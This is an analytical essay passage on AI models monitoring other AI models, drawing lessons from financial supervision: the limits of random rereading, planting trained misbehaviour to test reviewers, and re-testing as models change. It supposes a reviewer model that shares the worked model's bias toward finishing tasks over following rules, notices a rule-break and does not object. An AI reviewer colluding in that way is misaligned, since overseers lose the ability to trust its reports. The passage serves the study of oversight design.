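The lessons about who appoints the checker should transfer almost unchanged to AI systems overseeing other AI systems, because they concern companies and people. The arithmetic of shared errors should transfer too. A developer, like a financial supervisor, will learn little about how well its reviewing model catches another model's mistakes by testing it on mistakes that people planted.

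Random rereading works less well for overseeing AI systems than for financial supervision because the worst behaviour is so rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 unflagged transcripts contains something serious. If staff read 50 of them at random every week for a year and recognised every problem, they would have only about a 23% chance of finding even one. Planted cases are more practical, and developers can create them much more easily than a bank supervisor can. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave, then test whether the reviewer notices. They would still need to know whether misbehaviour trained into a model resembles the kind that develops on its own.

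Experience from finance can't answer that question, and it offers little evidence about a reviewer that shares the faulty aims of the system it reviews. A supervisor worries that its AI reader will make the same mistakes as the bank, but has no particular reason to fear that the reader favours the bank's interests. If training has left two models with the same tendency to put finishing a task above following the rules, the one reviewing may notice that the other broke a rule and not object. Only experiments on the models can show how often this happens.

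Those experiments would also need repeating, because a bank's habits change over years, but a developer may replace both the working model and the reviewer within months, and the old pair's miss rate may be wrong for the new one. In its June progress report, METR (2026) favoured periodic assessments of a whole company over checks on a single model at release. Bank supervisors similarly reassess each bank every year instead of relying on the licence it received when it opened.
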